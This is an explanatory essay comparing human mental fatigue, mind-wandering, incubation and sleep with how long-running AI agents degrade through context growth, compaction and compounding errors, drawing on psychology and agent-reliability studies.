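# Do fatigue and mind-wandering serve a purpose that tireless AI agents lack?

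## Human limits, AI agents and what it means to serve a purpose

People who do demanding mental work tire after a few hours. Their thoughts drift, they take breaks, and at night they sleep. Psychologists have long asked whether these limits only reduce working time or also do some good, for instance by helping people find new ideas or notice their own mistakes. Since companies began to run AI agents, the question has mattered to engineers too. An agent is a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as web search and reading the results. Agents do not tire, daydream or sleep, and can work on the same piece of software all night, but they too get worse over long runs. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes one cause, which is that a model's reasoning gets worse as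 its input grows. Engineers call this context rot.

If tiredness or daydreaming does something useful for people, agents may lack that benefit, and their designers may need to build a substitute. If not, tirelessness is simply an advantage, and the decline in agents' performance needs a separate remedy.

### The claim that agents are missing something

Some designers of AI agents think mind-wandering serves a purpose. In *Unified Mind Model*, a design for autonomous agents that they finished in 2023, Hu and Ying (2025) divide human thinking into two modes. Goal-directed thought follows a procedure to finish a task. Spontaneous thought includes daydreaming and, by their account, fills 30 to 50 per cent of waking hours. They say spontaneous thought represents exploration, which means trying options of unknown worth, and goal-directed thought represents exploitation, which means using what already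 works. They credit spontaneous thought with planning, replaying old memories and producing the solutions that come to people on walks. They concede that their own system has only the goal-directed mode.

The essay *LLM Daydreaming* makes the fullest case that mind-wandering serves a purpose AI lacks. It argues that human researchers never stop thinking, even asleep, whereas language models are frozen and have no "default mode", the background activity of a brain with nothing particular to do. It proposes a program that draws two random items from a memory store, prompts a model to look for a connection between them, has a second model score the result, and saves the good ones for later rounds. The author guesses that this could cost up to twenty times as much as ordinary use. The essay starts from the premise that no language model had yet made a breakthrough, which is out of date because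 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so its case now rests on the argument from human psychology.

Other designs rely on the same argument. *ReMIND* (2026), which presents a system for generating ideas, starts from the premise that creative insight often comes in "offline or loosely constrained cognitive states" such as dreaming sleep. *Simulating Human Cognition* (2026) describes a "Dream Mode" in which an idle agent cuts itself off from outside input and reorganises its memories. Such programs may work well for other reasons, but the analogy with people supports them only to the extent that people benefit from these states.

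### Four human limits

Mental fatigue is the feeling that it is a strain to continue, and the drop in performance, that follow long demanding thought. Someone three hours into a tax return begins to misread figures and badly wants to stop. Goodman, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to inducing mental fatigue*, note that researchers still lack an agreed definition. In the laboratory, researchers usually induce mental fatigue with a tedious task. The most common was the Stroop task, used in 38 of the 72 studies reviewed, in which a person names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. In a control condition, participants do something easier, such as watching a video.

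A person may feel exhausted and make no more errors than before. *Do All Paths Lead to Mental Fatigue* therefore separates perceived fatigue, which people report, from fatigability, the drop in performance, which researchers measure, for example by comparing the first half of a 30-minute Stroop task with the second. There are competing theories of why effort feels unpleasant, several of which Otto (2026) reviews.

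Mind-wandering means thinking about something unrelated to the task at hand, as when a reader plans dinner while their eyes move down the page. It can happen without tiredness, even in the first minute of a task. Zedelius and Schooler (2020), in *Capturing the dynamics of creative daydreaming*, point out that people typically do not notice when it starts.

Incubation means setting an unsolved problem aside before trying it again. A person gives up on a crossword clue, has lunch, picks up the paper and sees the answer. Nobody can work without stopping, and incubation is a use people make of that limit. People easily confuse it with mind-wandering because the two often happen together, but incubation concerns what a person does with a problem, while mind-wandering concerns where their thoughts go. Someone who leaves the crossword and concentrates hard on cooking is incubating without mind-wandering.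 Zedelius and Schooler observe that the reverse also happens, as when a person goes for a walk to turn a problem over in a relaxed way and so hasn't set it aside.

Consolidation makes a new memory stable and fits it into what a person already knows. It is sleep-dependent if sleep helps the memory more than the same number of hours awake, as when a student who learns Spanish words recalls more of them after a night's sleep than after an equally long day. One proposed mechanism is replay, the reactivation of recent experience while no new experience comes in. Consolidation acts on material a person has already learned, whereas incubation concerns a problem that is still unsolved. An engineer who goes to bed stuck on a problem and wakes with a solution has rested, taken a break from the problem and slept, and only an experiment can show which of these mattered.

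### What "serving a purpose" can mean

In the strict biological sense, a trait has a function if natural selection kept it because of what it does. Animals have hearts because pumping blood kept their ancestors alive. Mind-wandering would have an evolved function if people whose thoughts strayed had left more descendants, perhaps because they planned better. Zedelius and Schooler report that wandering thoughts tend to drift towards current concerns and unfinished plans, which may help people keep sight of their goals. They still call it "not obvious" what, if anything, mind-wandering is for.

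A heart also makes a sound that helps doctors find faulty valves, but that sound is a useful by-product, not the reason animals have hearts. Daydreams could likewise produce good ideas simply because an idle brain stays active and some of that activity happens to be useful.

Another possible purpose is repair. *Brain endurance training as a strategy for reducing mental fatigue*, a perspective article, assumes that fatigue comes from a build-up of by-products of nerve-cell activity in the brain regions that control thought. On that assumption, rest is valuable because it gives the brain time to clear them, a benefit limited to systems that have such a build-up.

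Finally, a limit may be a plain failure with no benefit. A driver whose thoughts stray misses the exit and gets nothing in return.

These readings have different consequences for the design of agents. A limit may have evolved to solve a problem that any thinking system faces, such as when to give up on a bad approach, in which case agents need a solution too. If the limit has a useful by-product, designers can try to get that benefit directly without copying the limit. If the limit allows the brain to repair itself, a program that doesn't undergo the same biological wear has no use for it. If it is simply a failure, nobody would want to copy it. More than one reading can be true of the same limit, since sleep, for example, could both repair the brain and strengthen memories.

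Experiments rarely settle why a trait evolved, but they can do more to answer three narrower questions about each human limit discussed here. The first is whether the benefit is real, since many attractive findings in psychology have shrunk or vanished when other researchers repeated the study. The second is whether the limit itself produces the benefit. People who return from a break with an answer may owe it to rest, forgetting a wrong approach, a chance hint or simply having had more time. The third is whether an AI agent has the problem that the limit solves. Human studies can't settle this, because the answer depends on how agents work.

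### How a long-running agent works

An AI agent runs on a model whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Companies nearly always leave the weights unchanged once a model is in use. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) describes production assistants as "overwhelmingly" frozen in this sense. So a day's work does not change the model. Anything the agent gains from experience has to reach the model through its input, as *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains.

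That input has a maximum size, the context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Claude Fable 5, a recent model, has a window of a million tokens, according to Tirmazi and colleagues. They also describe a main loop that fits most popular agents, in which an ordinary program surrounds the model. When a user sends a message, the program combines it with the standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and passes everything to the model. If the model's output includes a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file, the program opens the file, adds the contents to the text so far and calls the model again. This can go on for dozens of rounds. When an output contains no tool request, the program shows it to the user and waits.

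The text grows with every round. Before it overflows the window, often at a threshold such as 95 per cent, the program replaces the history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by the model. This is called compaction. Later calls receive the summary instead of the history, and the next compaction summarises that summary and whatever has come since. The full transcript may still be in storage, but details omitted from the summary no longer reach the model. Compaction also selects what to keep before anyone knows what the later steps will require.

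Tirmazi and colleagues tested how much information compaction can lose. They put 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's compaction service, with a notice that later questions would only be about whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to random guessing, and a control experiment traced the errors to the compaction. This is an extreme case, because a long list of arbitrary items is about the hardest thing to summarise. A plan or a set of design decisions should be preserved better. Designers can also have the system restore the most important information. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system for writing computer-checkable proofs that does this. After each compaction, the coordinating agent gets back its task list and a summary of the helpers still at work. It can also look up the results of finished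 helpers, so it does not start the same jobs again.

An agent starts each session with no memory of earlier work unless it has saved notes in a memory file. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for users of Anthropic's models, describes an agent that reads eight long reviews of animals used in research on ageing, about 329,000 tokens in all. If the agent writes in its file that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate, it can open the file in the next session and build on that finding.

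Between sessions, the weights stay unchanged and any files the agent wrote remain, but the working context is lost. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) lists observations, tool outputs and intermediate reasoning as what disappears with it. Some services keep a complete log. In the design described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a new process can read the log after a crash and resume from the last recorded event. But the log is stored on disk, and the model receives only the parts that the surrounding program loads.

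During a pause, the model computes nothing until the next call, though a program the agent started may keep running in the background. Bailian, a Chinese platform for hosting agents, reflects this in its pricing by charging for the time a session runs but not for idle time. The length of the pause makes no difference to the model. Agents that seem to think unprompted do so because someone has arranged it. In the experiment behind *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), agents without any task kept going because the system called them again as soon as they finished a response. The "Dream Mode" is also scheduled. A human brain stays active over lunch, which might in principle help with an unsolved problem. An agent can benefit from a break only if what the model reads afterwards has changed.

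### How to read a meta-analysis

The human evidence comes largely from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies of one question. To put different tests on one scale, researchers convert each result into an effect size. The most common is d, the difference between two groups' means in units of standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals' scores spread:

d = (mean of treated group − mean of control group) / standard deviation

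Hedges' g is slightly smaller than d, to correct for the tendency of small studies to overstate the effect size. With 20 people in each group, the correction is about 2 per cent. Goodman and colleagues use a common set of labels, in which effects below 0.2 are trivial, 0.2 to 0.49 small, 0.5 to 0.79 moderate, and 0.8 or more large.

If people who take a break score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average than people who do not (d = 0.3), a randomly chosen person who took a break has a 58 per cent chance of outscoring a randomly chosen person who did not. This assumes that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. The difference between the two people's scores then has a mean of 0.3 standard deviations and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, so the chance is the share of a standard normal curve below 0.3/1.41 = 0.21. It would be 50 per cent with no effect and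 71 per cent with d = 0.8. A small effect can therefore matter across thousands of people or tasks and still be very hard to notice in any one of them.

Some studies measure how closely two things vary together, such as how often people daydream and how creative they are, rather than comparing groups. They report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. With two groups of equal size, d = 0.3 corresponds to an r of about 0.15. A correlation alone does not show that daydreaming makes people creative, since being creative may instead make people daydream more.

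Every estimate comes with a confidence interval, usually at 95 per cent. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals they computed would contain the true value. For d = 0.3 with 50 people per group, the interval runs from roughly −0.09 to 0.69. Because this includes zero, researchers cannot distinguish a small benefit from none with a study of that size. With 500 people per group, the interval narrows to between 0.18 and 0.42. Pooling many small studies also narrows the interval.

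An average can hide large differences between studies, so researchers look for moderators, which are features of a study that go along with a larger or smaller effect. Goodman and colleagues, for example, compared fatiguing tasks of under 30 minutes with longer ones. Such comparisons are suggestive at best, because studies with tasks of different lengths usually differ in other ways too.

Publication bias is harder to deal with. Researchers and journals tend to publish striking results and leave null results unpublished, which pushes the published average above the true effect. Egger's test checks for one symptom of this bias, whether small studies report bigger effects than large ones. The trim-and-fill method estimates the missing studies and recalculates the average with them included. Both methods infer the unpublished studies from the pattern of the published ones and can be wrong about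 them. A single large replication, with methods and analysis fixed in advance, can therefore deserve more trust than an average of dozens of small studies.

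## Why thinking tires people

People will give up money to avoid hard thinking. Much of the evidence comes from the N-back task, in which letters appear one at a time and the participant judges whether each matches the letter N places earlier. The 1-back version requires remembering only the previous letter, while the 3-back version requires holding three letters in order and updating the list with every new one. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau report in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (2026) that people rate the task as more effortful as N rises and usually pick the easier of two levels. They forgo payment and will even choose physical pain to avoid the hardest levels.

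A theory of mental effort has to explain why harder versions of a task feel worse, and a theory of mental fatigue also has to explain why the same version feels worse after several hours.

### Willpower as a fuel

For years the dominant explanation was Roy Baumeister's theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited supply, probably glucose in the blood. In this theory, people who have just used their willpower have little left until it recovers. The writer Scott Young describes the theory as one of the major ones damaged by the replication crisis, in which many psychology findings failed to hold up in repeat studies. The glucose explanation turned out to be highly implausible. Rewards or a change in beliefs about willpower can also make tired people persist, which should not happen if their supply had run out.

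Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) favour a biological explanation of fatigue in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters...*, but they too judge that the depletion theory lacks empirical support. They add that it cannot explain why self-control would drain a general supply of energy when vision does not.

### The cost of what a person is not doing

Someone concentrating on a tax return cannot plan a holiday at the same time. *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* suggests that the unpleasant feeling of effort reflects the value of what the person could be doing instead. In this model, the brain compares the estimated value of the current task with that of other uses of the same mental capacity. As an alternative becomes more attractive, attention moves towards it and performance on the current task drops.

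The model implies a simple rule:

continue while v(t) > a

Here v(t) is the value of the next minute on the current task after t minutes, and a is the value of a minute on the best alternative. Suppose someone is checking a long report for mistakes. They find the obvious ones first, so the value of the next minute starts at 6 points and falls by 1 point every 20 minutes. Answering messages is worth 3 points a minute throughout. After 20 minutes, checking is still worth 5 points a minute, so the person continues. After 60 minutes, the two activities are worth the same, and it is time to stop. If a more interesting job worth 5 points a minute turns up, the stopping point comes at 20 minutes instead. If the employer adds a bonus of 2 points a minute for checking, and the alternative is still messages, it comes at 100 minutes. No resource has run out in any of these cases, so the rule can explain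 why rewards revive tired people.

Otto and colleagues cite recent studies in which opportunity costs partly explained changes in how hard people worked and how tired or bored they said they were, but they add that the rule does not by itself explain the N-back results. If the best alternative to the task is daydreaming, a minute of it is worth the same whether the person gives it up for a 2-back or a 3-back, so both should feel equally effortful.

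The model can still fit this result if people can daydream a little during the easier version. If a minute of undisturbed daydreaming is worth 4 points and the 2-back leaves half of a person's capacity free, a person doing the 2-back gives up 2 points a minute. In a 3-back that leaves nothing free, they give up all 4. This explanation works only with a particular definition of opportunity cost. Otto and colleagues think that definition is too flexible, and a theory is hard to refute if its definition can be adjusted to fit each result.

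Wiehler and colleagues object for a different reason. If the brain can work out that another activity is worth more, it could switch without making anyone feel exhausted. That argument seems hasty, because the feeling may be how the comparison changes behaviour, much as hunger gets people to eat. Their other example is harder to answer. People with burnout or depression feel too tired for activities they could enjoy, whereas a mechanism for steering them to better options should draw them towards those activities. Even so, a mechanism can malfunction in illness and still serve a purpose in health.

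### Why people can do only one hard thing at a time

The opportunity-cost rule is based on the assumption that demanding tasks compete. It is not obvious why they should, since the brain could in principle have several independent control systems. One explanation is that different tasks share representations, the patterns of brain activity that stand for things such as "left" or "the last letter". Sharing helps people apply what they learned on one task to another. But two tasks that use the same patterns at the same time interfere with each other, and even a small overlap can ruin both. The brain therefore has to prioritize one task and hold the others back, and the person feels the loss of whatever has to wait.

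On this account, a task should take more effort the longer the brain has to keep other tasks out and the more those tasks resemble it. Otto and colleagues find some support for both predictions. People would rather update the contents of memory often than hold the same contents for a long time. They also avoid switching between tasks that use the same stimuli and responses under different rules. When researchers asked participants what wage they would want for slightly different versions of the N-back, resisting distractors was one of the parts of the task that added more to the wage.

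The account also suggests why a 2-back task feels worse than a 1-back. Each letter in a 2-back requires more operations, which leaves less room for anything else, though Otto and colleagues present this as speculation. If the account is right, human attention is limited as a side effect of having a brain that learns and generalises well.

### Effort as information

Another theory puts a number on each act of thinking. Before a stimulus appears, a person has expectations about which response will be right, and the stimulus changes them. The theory measures the size of that change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

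D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

In this formula, q(x) is the probability of response x before the stimulus, p(x) is its probability after it, and the sum runs over all responses. The result is in bits. The more bits the brain has to process, the more effort the person feels.

Someone who learns which of two equally likely keys is correct has processed log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. With eight equally likely keys, it is 3 bits. Habits also affect the amount. If a person expects to give a habitual response with a probability of 90 per cent, giving it requires processing only 0.15 bits, while overriding it requires 3.3 bits. In the Stroop task, reading the word is the habit and naming the ink colour requires overriding it, which fits the experience that naming the colour is harder.

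The N-back always has two possible answers, so the number of options cannot explain why higher levels feel worse. The difference must come from the letters held in memory. Otto and colleagues illustrated this with small simulated neural networks. Each new letter changed the internal state of a network trained on the 2-back more than that of one trained on the 1-back, because the 2-back network also had to store information it would need only later.

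This theory doesn't easily explain why people prefer frequent updating, since updating is what uses bits. It doesn't easily explain fatigue either. The same update uses the same number of bits at nine in the morning and at five in the afternoon, and practice should reduce that number by making the right response easier to predict.

### Effort as energy

The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, although it makes up only 2 per cent of the body's mass. Most of that energy keeps the brain in its normal state. About a fifth of it, or about 4 per cent of the body's energy use, varies with what the person is doing.

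Network control theory, a branch of engineering mathematics, offers one way to connect this energy with effort. It treats the brain as a network whose activity moves from one state to another. Connections between regions make some states easier to reach than others, and the theory estimates the energy needed to reach each one. Habits correspond to easy states, while holding three letters in order corresponds to an unstable state that takes energy to reach and more energy to maintain. So the theory can explain why it is tiring both to update what is in mind and to hold it there. Otto and colleagues also show that it overlaps with the information theory, because under some assumptions the energy needed to change a state can be rewritten as a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

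A pianist or programmer who is completely absorbed in their work often feels little effort, which would be surprising if people simply felt how much energy they were using. Otto and colleagues therefore discuss the possibility that people feel the gap between the energy they spend and the progress they notice. Effort would then feel worst when someone works hard without making progress, which would make it a useful signal of being stuck.

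There is some evidence that brains save energy even when food is plentiful. When researchers increased the energy supply in the nerve cells of flies' and mice's memory circuits, the animals' long-term memory improved. These cells seem to have evolved to supply less energy than they could.

### What a day of hard thinking does to the brain

Thinking might tire people because something harmful builds up in the brain, rather than because the brain runs short of fuel. Wiehler and colleagues tested this by having 40 people work for 6.25 hours on two tasks, with 24 people doing hard versions and 16 doing easy ones. In both tasks, a letter appeared every 1.6 seconds. In the N-back task, participants judged whether each letter matched the one shown three letters earlier in the hard version, or one letter earlier in the easy version. In the other task, the colour of each letter determined whether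 they had to judge it as a vowel or consonant, or as upper or lower case. The rule changed 12 times in 24 letters for the hard group and once for the easy group.

After each block of 24 letters, participants made four choices between a smaller reward with little or no drawback and €50 with a bigger drawback. The drawback was a delay in payment, half an hour of mental work, half an hour on an exercise bike, or a risk of winning nothing. The researchers adjusted the smaller rewards so that each person started the day choosing them about half the time.

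Both groups kept their accuracy above 80 per cent, and the hard group's accuracy did not fall any faster. Reported fatigue also grew at about the same rate in both groups, so the ratings seem to reflect a long day in a laboratory more than the difficulty of the work. Over the day, however, people in the hard group shifted towards options that involved less waiting or effort, compared with the easy group. If hard work had no real effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. Choices about risk showed no such shift. The hard group's pupils also widened less and less while they were making choices, a sign that they were putting less effort into deciding.

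The researchers then looked for a chemical cause with magnetic resonance spectroscopy, a scan that estimates the concentration of substances in living tissue. They focused on glutamate, the main chemical that nerve cells use to excite one another, which can be toxic if too much collects outside the cells. By the end of the day, the hard group had more glutamate than the easy group in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate control of thought, but not in the visual cortex. Another scan suggested that glutamate and a related substance, glutamine, were moving more freely in the hard group, which would fit a build-up outside the cells. Wiehler and colleagues propose that the brain responds to this build-up by making further control more effortful, so that it can clear the excess.

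Mathias Pessiglione, one of the researchers, told the press that fatigue makes people stop "to preserve the integrity of brain functioning" (quoted in Millson, 2022, *Thinking Too Hard Really Can Make You Tired, Scientists Say*). If he is right, fatigue is a warning, whereas the opportunity-cost model treats it as a prompt to switch to something better.

The chemical evidence is weaker than this suggests. The team expected glutamate to rise in the hard group, but the groups differed mainly because glutamate fell in the easy group. They suggest that the unfamiliar scanner had already raised everyone's level in the morning. People whose choices shifted more tended to show a larger change in how freely the molecules moved (r = 0.43), but the link with glutamate concentration was weaker and could easily be due to chance (r = 0.30, p = 0.24).

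Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, shows that the difference in glutamate between the groups was too large to be a build-up outside the cells. The difference was about 10 per cent, or roughly 1 millimole per litre of tissue. The space outside the cells makes up about a fifth of the cortex, so if all the extra glutamate were there, its concentration would be about 5 millimoles per litre. A hundredth of that concentration kills nerve cells within minutes. Möller also notes that the researchers took no measurement before the tasks began. The easy group may have got used to its task, so that its brain cells needed less energy and glutamate fell. He thinks the hard group could equally have used up some resource, which is the idea the build-up theory was meant to replace.

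Four years later, Monai (2026) likewise concluded in *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery* that the scans cannot show whether the signal reflects glutamate outside the cells or a change in how cells produce, use or transport it.

The shift in choices has better support. The same laboratory had found it in an earlier study of day-long mental work, along with reduced activity in the prefrontal cortex. *The Neurobiology of Cognitive Fatigue and Its Influence on Effort-Based Choice* describes a similar result from another laboratory, which tested people before and after tiring memory work. According to Scientific American's *How mental exhaustion changes the choices you make*, the 28 participants could take an easy memory test for $1 or a harder one for up to $8. As they tired, they became much less likely to choose the harder test. Signals between the prefrontal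 cortex and the insula, a region that monitors the state of the body, also grew stronger. The study did not measure glutamate, so it does not explain the chemistry behind the change in behaviour.

Changing tasks could help to separate the theories. If fatigue signals that something better is available, a more rewarding task should bring relief even if it is just as demanding. If fatigue signals a build-up, the person needs rest or easier work. The effect of money does not distinguish the theories, because Wiehler and colleagues also allow that a large enough reward can outweigh the effect of the build-up.

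### Lapses after a night without sleep

Sleep loss is a clearer case of the brain interrupting work, though it causes a different kind of tiredness from hard thinking. In *Attentional failures after sleep deprivation are locked to joint neurovascular, pupil and cerebrospinal fluid flow dynamics*, Yang, Williams and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when sleepy people briefly stop paying attention. They tested 26 volunteers twice, once rested and once after a night awake (MIT News, *This is your brain without sleep*). In one task, participants watched a cross on a screen and pressed a button whenever it turned into a square. After the sleepless night, they responded more slowly and missed some changes.

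During these lapses, the fluid surrounding the brain flowed outwards, and it flowed back once attention recovered. Such waves normally occur in sleep, when they help remove waste. The pupils began to narrow about 12 seconds before the outflow, and breathing and heart rate slowed. The researchers think attention may lapse because a sleep-deprived brain is trying to catch up on maintenance.

The fluid probably doesn't cause the lapse, since Yang and colleagues found that the pulses follow the loss of attention. A common control system probably produces both. A pulse of fluid also doesn't prove that the brain removed any waste in those few seconds. If the maintenance explanation is correct, such lapses serve a purpose for the brain, but the person still gains nothing from missing the signal.

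### The signal and the impairment

Fatigue includes a signal to stop or switch tasks and a rise in errors, and each can occur without the other. In Wiehler's experiment, hard work changed people's choices but didn't make their accuracy fall any faster, perhaps because they earned money for correct answers. Conversely, drivers can fail to notice how tired they are and keep making mistakes.

Other experiments did find that mental fatigue made performance worse. *Effort-based decision-making and cognitive fatigue*, an editorial introducing a collection of studies, describes four of them. In one, participants did a demanding memory task for 24 minutes and then spent 45 minutes on a task that required them to hold back a tempting wrong response, which they became less able to do as time went on. In another, 32 minutes of the memory task made people worse at pointing with their arm, and signs of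 fatigue lasted for 20 minutes after the memory task ended.

The signal could be useful even if the impairment has no benefit, just as a fuel gauge is useful although running out of fuel is not. The impairment would be useful in its own right only if worse control improved some kind of thinking.

### Are tired people more creative?

That could plausibly happen because a person who is less able to suppress irrelevant thoughts makes more errors on routine tasks, but may also stumble on an idea that a more focused person would have dismissed. Mareike Wieth and Rose Zacks tested this in 2011 with 428 students, as Jarrett (2012) recounts in *You're most creative when you're at your groggiest*. They used a questionnaire to classify 195 as evening people, 28 as morning people and the rest as having no clear preference. They tested half the students between 8.30 and 9.30 in the morning and the others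 between 4 and 5.30 in the afternoon.

Students had four minutes for each of six problems. Three were insight problems, which people solve by seeing them in a new way. In one, a prisoner in a tower has a rope that reaches only halfway to the ground, but escapes by dividing it in half and tying the pieces together. The solution is that the prisoner split the rope lengthwise. The other three problems needed steady calculation, such as working out the ages of a father and son from two facts about them.

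Students solved more insight problems at their worse time of day:

| Insight problem | Solved at worse time of day | Solved at better time of day | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56% | 51% | 5 points |
| B | 22% | 16% | 6 points |
| C | 49% | 31% | 18 points |

Time of day made no consistent difference to the calculation problems. Students without a preference did no better in the morning, which counts against the idea that mornings are good for insight. That idea could otherwise have explained the result, because most students with a preference were evening people.

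Most of the benefit comes from a single problem. If about 110 students contributed to each percentage, differences of 5 or 6 points could easily be due to chance, but a difference of 18 points probably would not be. Averaged over the three problems, the success rates are 42 and 33 per cent, a difference that is probably not due to chance alone. A pilot study with 34 participants found a larger gap, 51 against 26 per cent, but small studies often overstate effects. Three problems are weak evidence for a general claim about creativity, especially when two of them show only small differences.

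This experiment also doesn't establish the popular claim that tiredness helps creativity. Wieth and Zacks varied the time of day and did not induce mental fatigue. An evening person at 8.30 in the morning is groggy, but has not spent hours thinking hard. If their explanation is right, mental fatigue should help too, because it also weakens the ability to suppress unwanted responses, but they did not test this. They also did not test whether people produce more original ideas when they are tired, which is a different skill from solving a puzzle with one correct answer.

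### What a system without a metabolism could use

An AI agent has no brain cells to protect, so fatigue could be useful to it only as a signal to switch to something better. Designers have no reason to copy the rise in errors that comes with human fatigue. Even if weaker control does help people solve insight problems, a designer could make a model's output more varied only at the steps where unusual ideas are useful.

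The comparison behind the opportunity-cost rule does not depend on biology. It requires estimates of what the next step and the best alternative would achieve, and a way to switch. An agent that has already tried 30 fixes for the same bug needs some way to detect that a different approach, or a question to the user, is now worth more than another fix. People find such a task increasingly unpleasant, which prompts them to switch, but an agent needs a stopping rule for this.

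The right time to stop may be later for an agent than for a person. A person who keeps working on one hard problem has to neglect others. A company can start a second copy of an agent for another task, so letting the first one continue may cost only the extra computing. If that cost is low, continuing can make sense even when each further step has only a small chance of success, as long as the quality of the agent's work does not decline.

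## How AI agents decline over long runs

An agent's work usually gets worse over a long run, even though nothing in the agent tires. Simple arithmetic explains part of the decline.

### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose an agent has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step of a 100-step task right, and any mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, it is about 90 per cent. The agent is as reliable at step 100 as it was at step 1, but a longer task gives it more chances to fail.

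Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around and ask how many steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run falls to a chosen level:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Here p is the accuracy per step, s is the chosen chance of success and H is the number of steps. For a 50 per cent chance of success, a model can complete 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy, 138 at 99.5 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish, so an improvement that hardly shows on a short test can make a big difference on a long task.

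The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. But an agent that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and fix the fault. If checks catch nine out of ten errors and the agent fixes all of those, 99 per cent accuracy becomes 99.9 per cent, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an uncorrected error rises from 37 to 90 per cent. The formula also assumes that a mistake leaves the accuracy of later steps unchanged. If mistakes make further mistakes more likely, the formula overestimates the chance of success.

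### How earlier errors lead to later ones

Sinha and colleagues tested that second assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models in this test answered without writing out any reasoning first. Nearly all of them got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B (32 billion weights), had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

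The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This kept an old mistake from automatically lowering later scores. Accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on.

Accuracy could have declined because the text in the context window was getting longer, or because it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. All the histories were equally long, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

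Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had an effect. The drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect. But the more errors the researchers planted in the history, the more new errors the models made, a tendency called self-conditioning. Size did not help with this, and even the largest models declined.

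A likely explanation is that language models are trained largely to predict which words come next in a text, so they learn to continue patterns, including patterns of mistakes. After a page of sums full of mistakes, a model is more likely to make another mistake than after a page of correct ones. The same ability lets a model pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, so it is hard to stop models from repeating mistakes without making them worse at learning from examples.

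Reasoning did remove the effect in this task. Training that rewards correct answers teaches some Qwen3 models to write out their reasoning before they respond. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest that this training may have oriented the models toward the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which they suggest may weaken the influence of those turns. Asking a model to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and neither did asking it to check its previous total at every turn. Checking helped some models at first, but it filled the context window sooner, and the models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it.

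A simpler remedy, limiting the context to the most recent turns, worked for Gemma3-12B, which had no such training. Smaller sliding windows kept the model accurate for longer because old mistakes dropped out of the context. The model didn't need the earlier turns, since the next total depends only on the last total and the new word.

Most of today's agents use models that reason, so self-conditioning in this narrow form may no longer be their main problem. Adding numbers is also much simpler than real work. Sinha and colleagues looked for the same effect in annotated failures from three sets of more realistic agent tasks. They judged that 20 to 48 per cent of the failures looked similar, for instance because the agent kept repeating a failed action. This is weaker evidence than the planted errors gave, because a hard task can cause both the first failure and the later ones.

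### Is it the steps or the length of the text?

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that shortening long or error-filled histories, which might be expected to help, can make agents perform worse. The study covers 10,664 runs of nine models, six with weights that anyone can download and three commercial. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Current agents are far more capable.

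Three of the four tasks give the model a sequence of instructions. In the first, it keeps track of several account balances and reports one of them at the end. In the second, it follows a single variable through a series of assignments mixed with irrelevant ones. In the third, it applies a series of edits to a short string of characters. A program computes the right answer in each case, so nobody has to judge the results. Performance fell fastest on the string edits, where an early mistake carries through to every later step.

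Mittal ran these tasks three ways, with the same instructions each time. In the natural regime, the model received one instruction per turn and saw the whole history. In the compressed regime, it also received one instruction per turn, but saw only recent history and a record of the current state. In the padded regime, it received all the instructions in a single message.

Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fell by about a third in the natural and padded regimes and by half in the compressed regime. Measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, the declines were 0.44 in the natural regime, 0.40 in the padded regime and 0.69 in the compressed regime. The difference between the natural and compressed regimes is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.000003), while the declines in the natural and padded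 regimes are statistically indistinguishable.

An example shows how much this matters. Assume a 90 per cent chance of success at 2 steps. Going from 2 to 32 steps takes four doublings, so the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.44 in the natural regime and to −0.56 in the compressed regime. The last row of the table shows what would happen if every step had the same independent chance of success:

| Steps | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
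|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural regime | 90% | 85% | 79% | 71% | 61% |
| Compressed regime | 90% | 82% | 69% | 53% | 36% |
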